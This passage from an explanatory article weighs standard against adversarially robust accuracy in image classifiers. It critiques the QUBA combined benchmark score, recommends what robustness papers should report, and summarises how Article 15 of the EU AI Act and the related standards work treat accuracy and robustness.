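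Moderate errors in the measured robust accuracy matter much less. If a better attack lowered it from 75.3% to 65%, the break-even share would rise only to 3.6%. Excluding invalid adversarial images might raise robust accuracy to about 80%, which would lower the break-even share to 2.9%.

A more serious problem is that robust accuracy averages over pictures the attacker didn't choose. The robust model has about a 24% chance (0.753⁵) of withstanding attacks on five randomly drawn pictures, so an attacker who tries all five has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. When one success is enough, such as getting a forbidden picture past a filter, the robust model may only delay the attacker.

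**Unknown q.** Both models' error rates rise linearly with q, so a developer who wants the fewest expected errors needs only the average of the plausible values of q, weighted by probability. A 90% chance of no attacks and a 10% chance of attacks on half of all inputs give an average of 5%, which favours the robust model. A cautious developer might instead compare the most error each wrong choice could add, which is 2.4 points for the robust model and 75.3 for the standard one. Choosing the standard model may also raise q, because attackers have more reason to target a model that is easily fooled.

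The same calculation can compare two robust models. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised a robust model's standard accuracy by 7.9 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. The resulting model ranks below the original on robust accuracy, but it makes fewer errors unless attackers alter more than about 90% of the inputs.

### Nine measures and a combined score

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models on nine measures, most of them familiar from the earlier experiments. The new ones are calibration error (how far a model's confidence differs from how often it is right), class balance (how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes) and the number of weights, a rough guide to running costs. Object focus measures how little accuracy depends on the background.

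They measured robustness to attack by averaging the results of the one-step attack and ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They divided this score, and the scores for corrupted images and other domains such as sketches, by the model's standard accuracy. The table gives rank correlations across all the models.

| Measure | Correlation with standard accuracy | Correlation with robustness to attack |
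|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attack | 0.44 | – |
| Robustness to corruption | 0.62 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Robustness to other domains | 0.35 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Calibration error | −0.12 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Object focus | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Shape bias | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Number of weights | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude from the 0.44 correlation that accuracy and adversarial robustness go together, contrary to Tsipras and colleagues. But the correlation comes from a collection of mostly standard models, so it mainly shows that more accurate standard models resist these attacks somewhat better. It doesn't show what adversarial training does to a given network. In the study's 11 matched pairs, which do test this, adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%, a drop close to Bunzel's matched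 gap for ImageNet.

In those pairs, robustness to other domains rose from 0.60 to 0.63. Hesse and colleagues count this as an improvement, although the difference was not statistically significant. The score is accuracy on the shifted images divided by standard accuracy, so it can rise even when accuracy on the shifted images falls. Multiplying each ratio by the average standard accuracy gives an estimated accuracy on those images of about 49% for the standard models and 47% for the robust ones.

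Some of the corruption scores look wrong. Of three standard RegNet models that differ mainly in size, the middle-sized one kept 2% of its accuracy on corrupted images, while the other two kept 52% and 60%. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a real weakness in one size. Several other groups of models have similarly low scores, so the correlations with corruption scores may be unreliable.

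The combined score, called QUBA, expresses each result as a number of standard deviations from the average model and takes a weighted mean:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here, s is the model's result on a measure, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the collection without its top and bottom tenths, and w is the measure's weight. The sign is reversed for calibration error and the number of weights in the model. The default weights are 1/3 for each of the three robustness measures, 1/2 each for object focus and shape bias, and 1 for each of the other four measures.

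None of the top five models under these settings is adversarially trained. EVA02-B/14, a transformer pre-trained without labels, comes first with a score of 1.08. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores −0.75, compared with −0.31 for the standard version, which ranks 214th.

Applied to the averages of the 11 pairs, the formula gives the average robust model about 0.44 less than its standard counterpart for accuracy and 0.17 less for class balance, but 0.20 more for robustness to attack and 0.45 more for shape bias. With the smaller effects included, these differences almost cancel. The robust model's score therefore depends more on the weight given to shape bias than on the weight given to robustness to attack. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that more shape bias isn't always better and allow users to reverse its sign. Reversing it would put the average robust model about one point behind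 its standard counterpart.

Changing the attack has an even larger effect. When Hesse and colleagues used AutoAttack instead, adversarially trained models took the top five places, with QUBA scores from 1.27 to 1.45. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the standard models to similarly low robustness scores, so the standard deviation of those scores fell from 0.11 to 0.03. An adversarially trained model with a robustness score of 0.72 is then more than 20 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 1.3 to its QUBA score. With the original attacks, the same model would probably have a QUBA score of about 0.3 and rank roughly 100th.

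For this reason, Hesse and colleagues don't use AutoAttack in their benchmark, though they note that a lower weight could correct the problem. But the milder attacks can make standard models look robust. Nineteen networks trained for up to 600 epochs with an improved standard recipe scored 0.47 under the milder attacks, close to the adversarially trained models' 0.52. Under AutoAttack, the nineteen networks scored 0.05 and the adversarially trained models scored 0.68. The adversarially trained models' higher score under the stronger attack suggests that the study used a smaller budget for AutoAttack, which makes the improved recipe's 0.05 look even worse.

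The ranking is more stable under other changes. Doubling the weight of accuracy, robustness, calibration or the two shortcut measures left the top five fairly similar. Estimating the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.97. Neither check would reveal the problem with the attacks.

### How much importance to give standard accuracy

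Standard accuracy is well suited to a first selection among standard models. Measuring it takes little compute or effort, because the model processes each image once and nobody has to design an attack. It is also easy to compare across papers, since researchers don't have to agree on a norm or a budget. In the QUBA study, it correlated in the desirable direction with every other measure except model size, and in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison it was a good predictor of average accuracy on changed images.

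Standard test accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour under attack, since even very accurate standard models fail against AutoAttack. It also correlates only weakly with calibration and shape bias. Small differences in accuracy between the best models are the least reliable, because some of them may reflect labelling habits in ImageNet. A developer choosing between models with 88% and 89% accuracy could reasonably base the choice on calibration or performance in the intended conditions. Ignoring the difference in accuracy would be harder to justify if the figures were 74% and 82%.

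Neither argument justifies replacing standard accuracy with another universal score. Any weighted average of standard and robust accuracy assumes a particular attack rate and treats all errors as equally serious. An unweighted average, for example, gives the accuracy when attackers alter half the inputs. That rate makes little sense for a photo album and might be too low for a filter under constant attack. Bunzel also declines to combine the two, because any single number hides information about the trade-off.

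A developer eventually needs one number to choose a model, such as the expected harm from errors in a particular system. Developers can calculate that number from separately published scores, but not from a published average alone, because the separate scores can't be recovered from it.

### What to report

RobustBench, Bunzel, and Hesse and colleagues all publish the separate scores, even where they also rank models. Bunzel adds that every paper on a robust model should report the accuracy of a standard one. If a paper reports only that a robust model has a standard accuracy of 84%, readers can't tell whether robust training lowered it by two points or ten. Bunzel attributes the omission partly to researchers' habit of comparing new robust models with earlier robust ones.

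The standard model should match the robust one in architecture, training data and amount of training. Bunzel proposes replacing the proxies in the current comparison with standard versions of the popular robust architectures. Training these would take much less compute than adversarial training.

The problems described in earlier sections suggest some further items:

- the norm, budget and exact attack behind each robust accuracy
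- the best available standard model as a second comparison, for readers who are choosing what to deploy
- accuracy for each class and each relevant shift, as well as the averages
- for ImageNet, accuracy on corrected labels

### Requirements in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, but it doesn't set a figure for accuracy or robustness. Developers must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the measures used. Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

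Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from researchers in this field. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings. Adversarial examples come under the next paragraph, on cybersecurity, which requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". A developer whose model does well on corrupted images could therefore still have to deal with attacks separately. The article doesn't mention a perturbation budget or a matched standard model. It leaves it to the Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks and measurement methods.

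Technical standards may supply some of the detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which its *General FAQ* lists as separate subjects. The cybersecurity standard is the furthest along. Its draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May and has clauses on adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

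Work on the other two, accuracy and robustness, is at an earlier stage. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards body, put both in one part. DIN now lists a separate project for each, both begun on 4 August 2026. The accuracy part will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a minimum score for image classifiers. Developers will probably still have to justify their own balance between standard and robust accuracy by estimating how often attacks will occur and how serious each kind of error would be.
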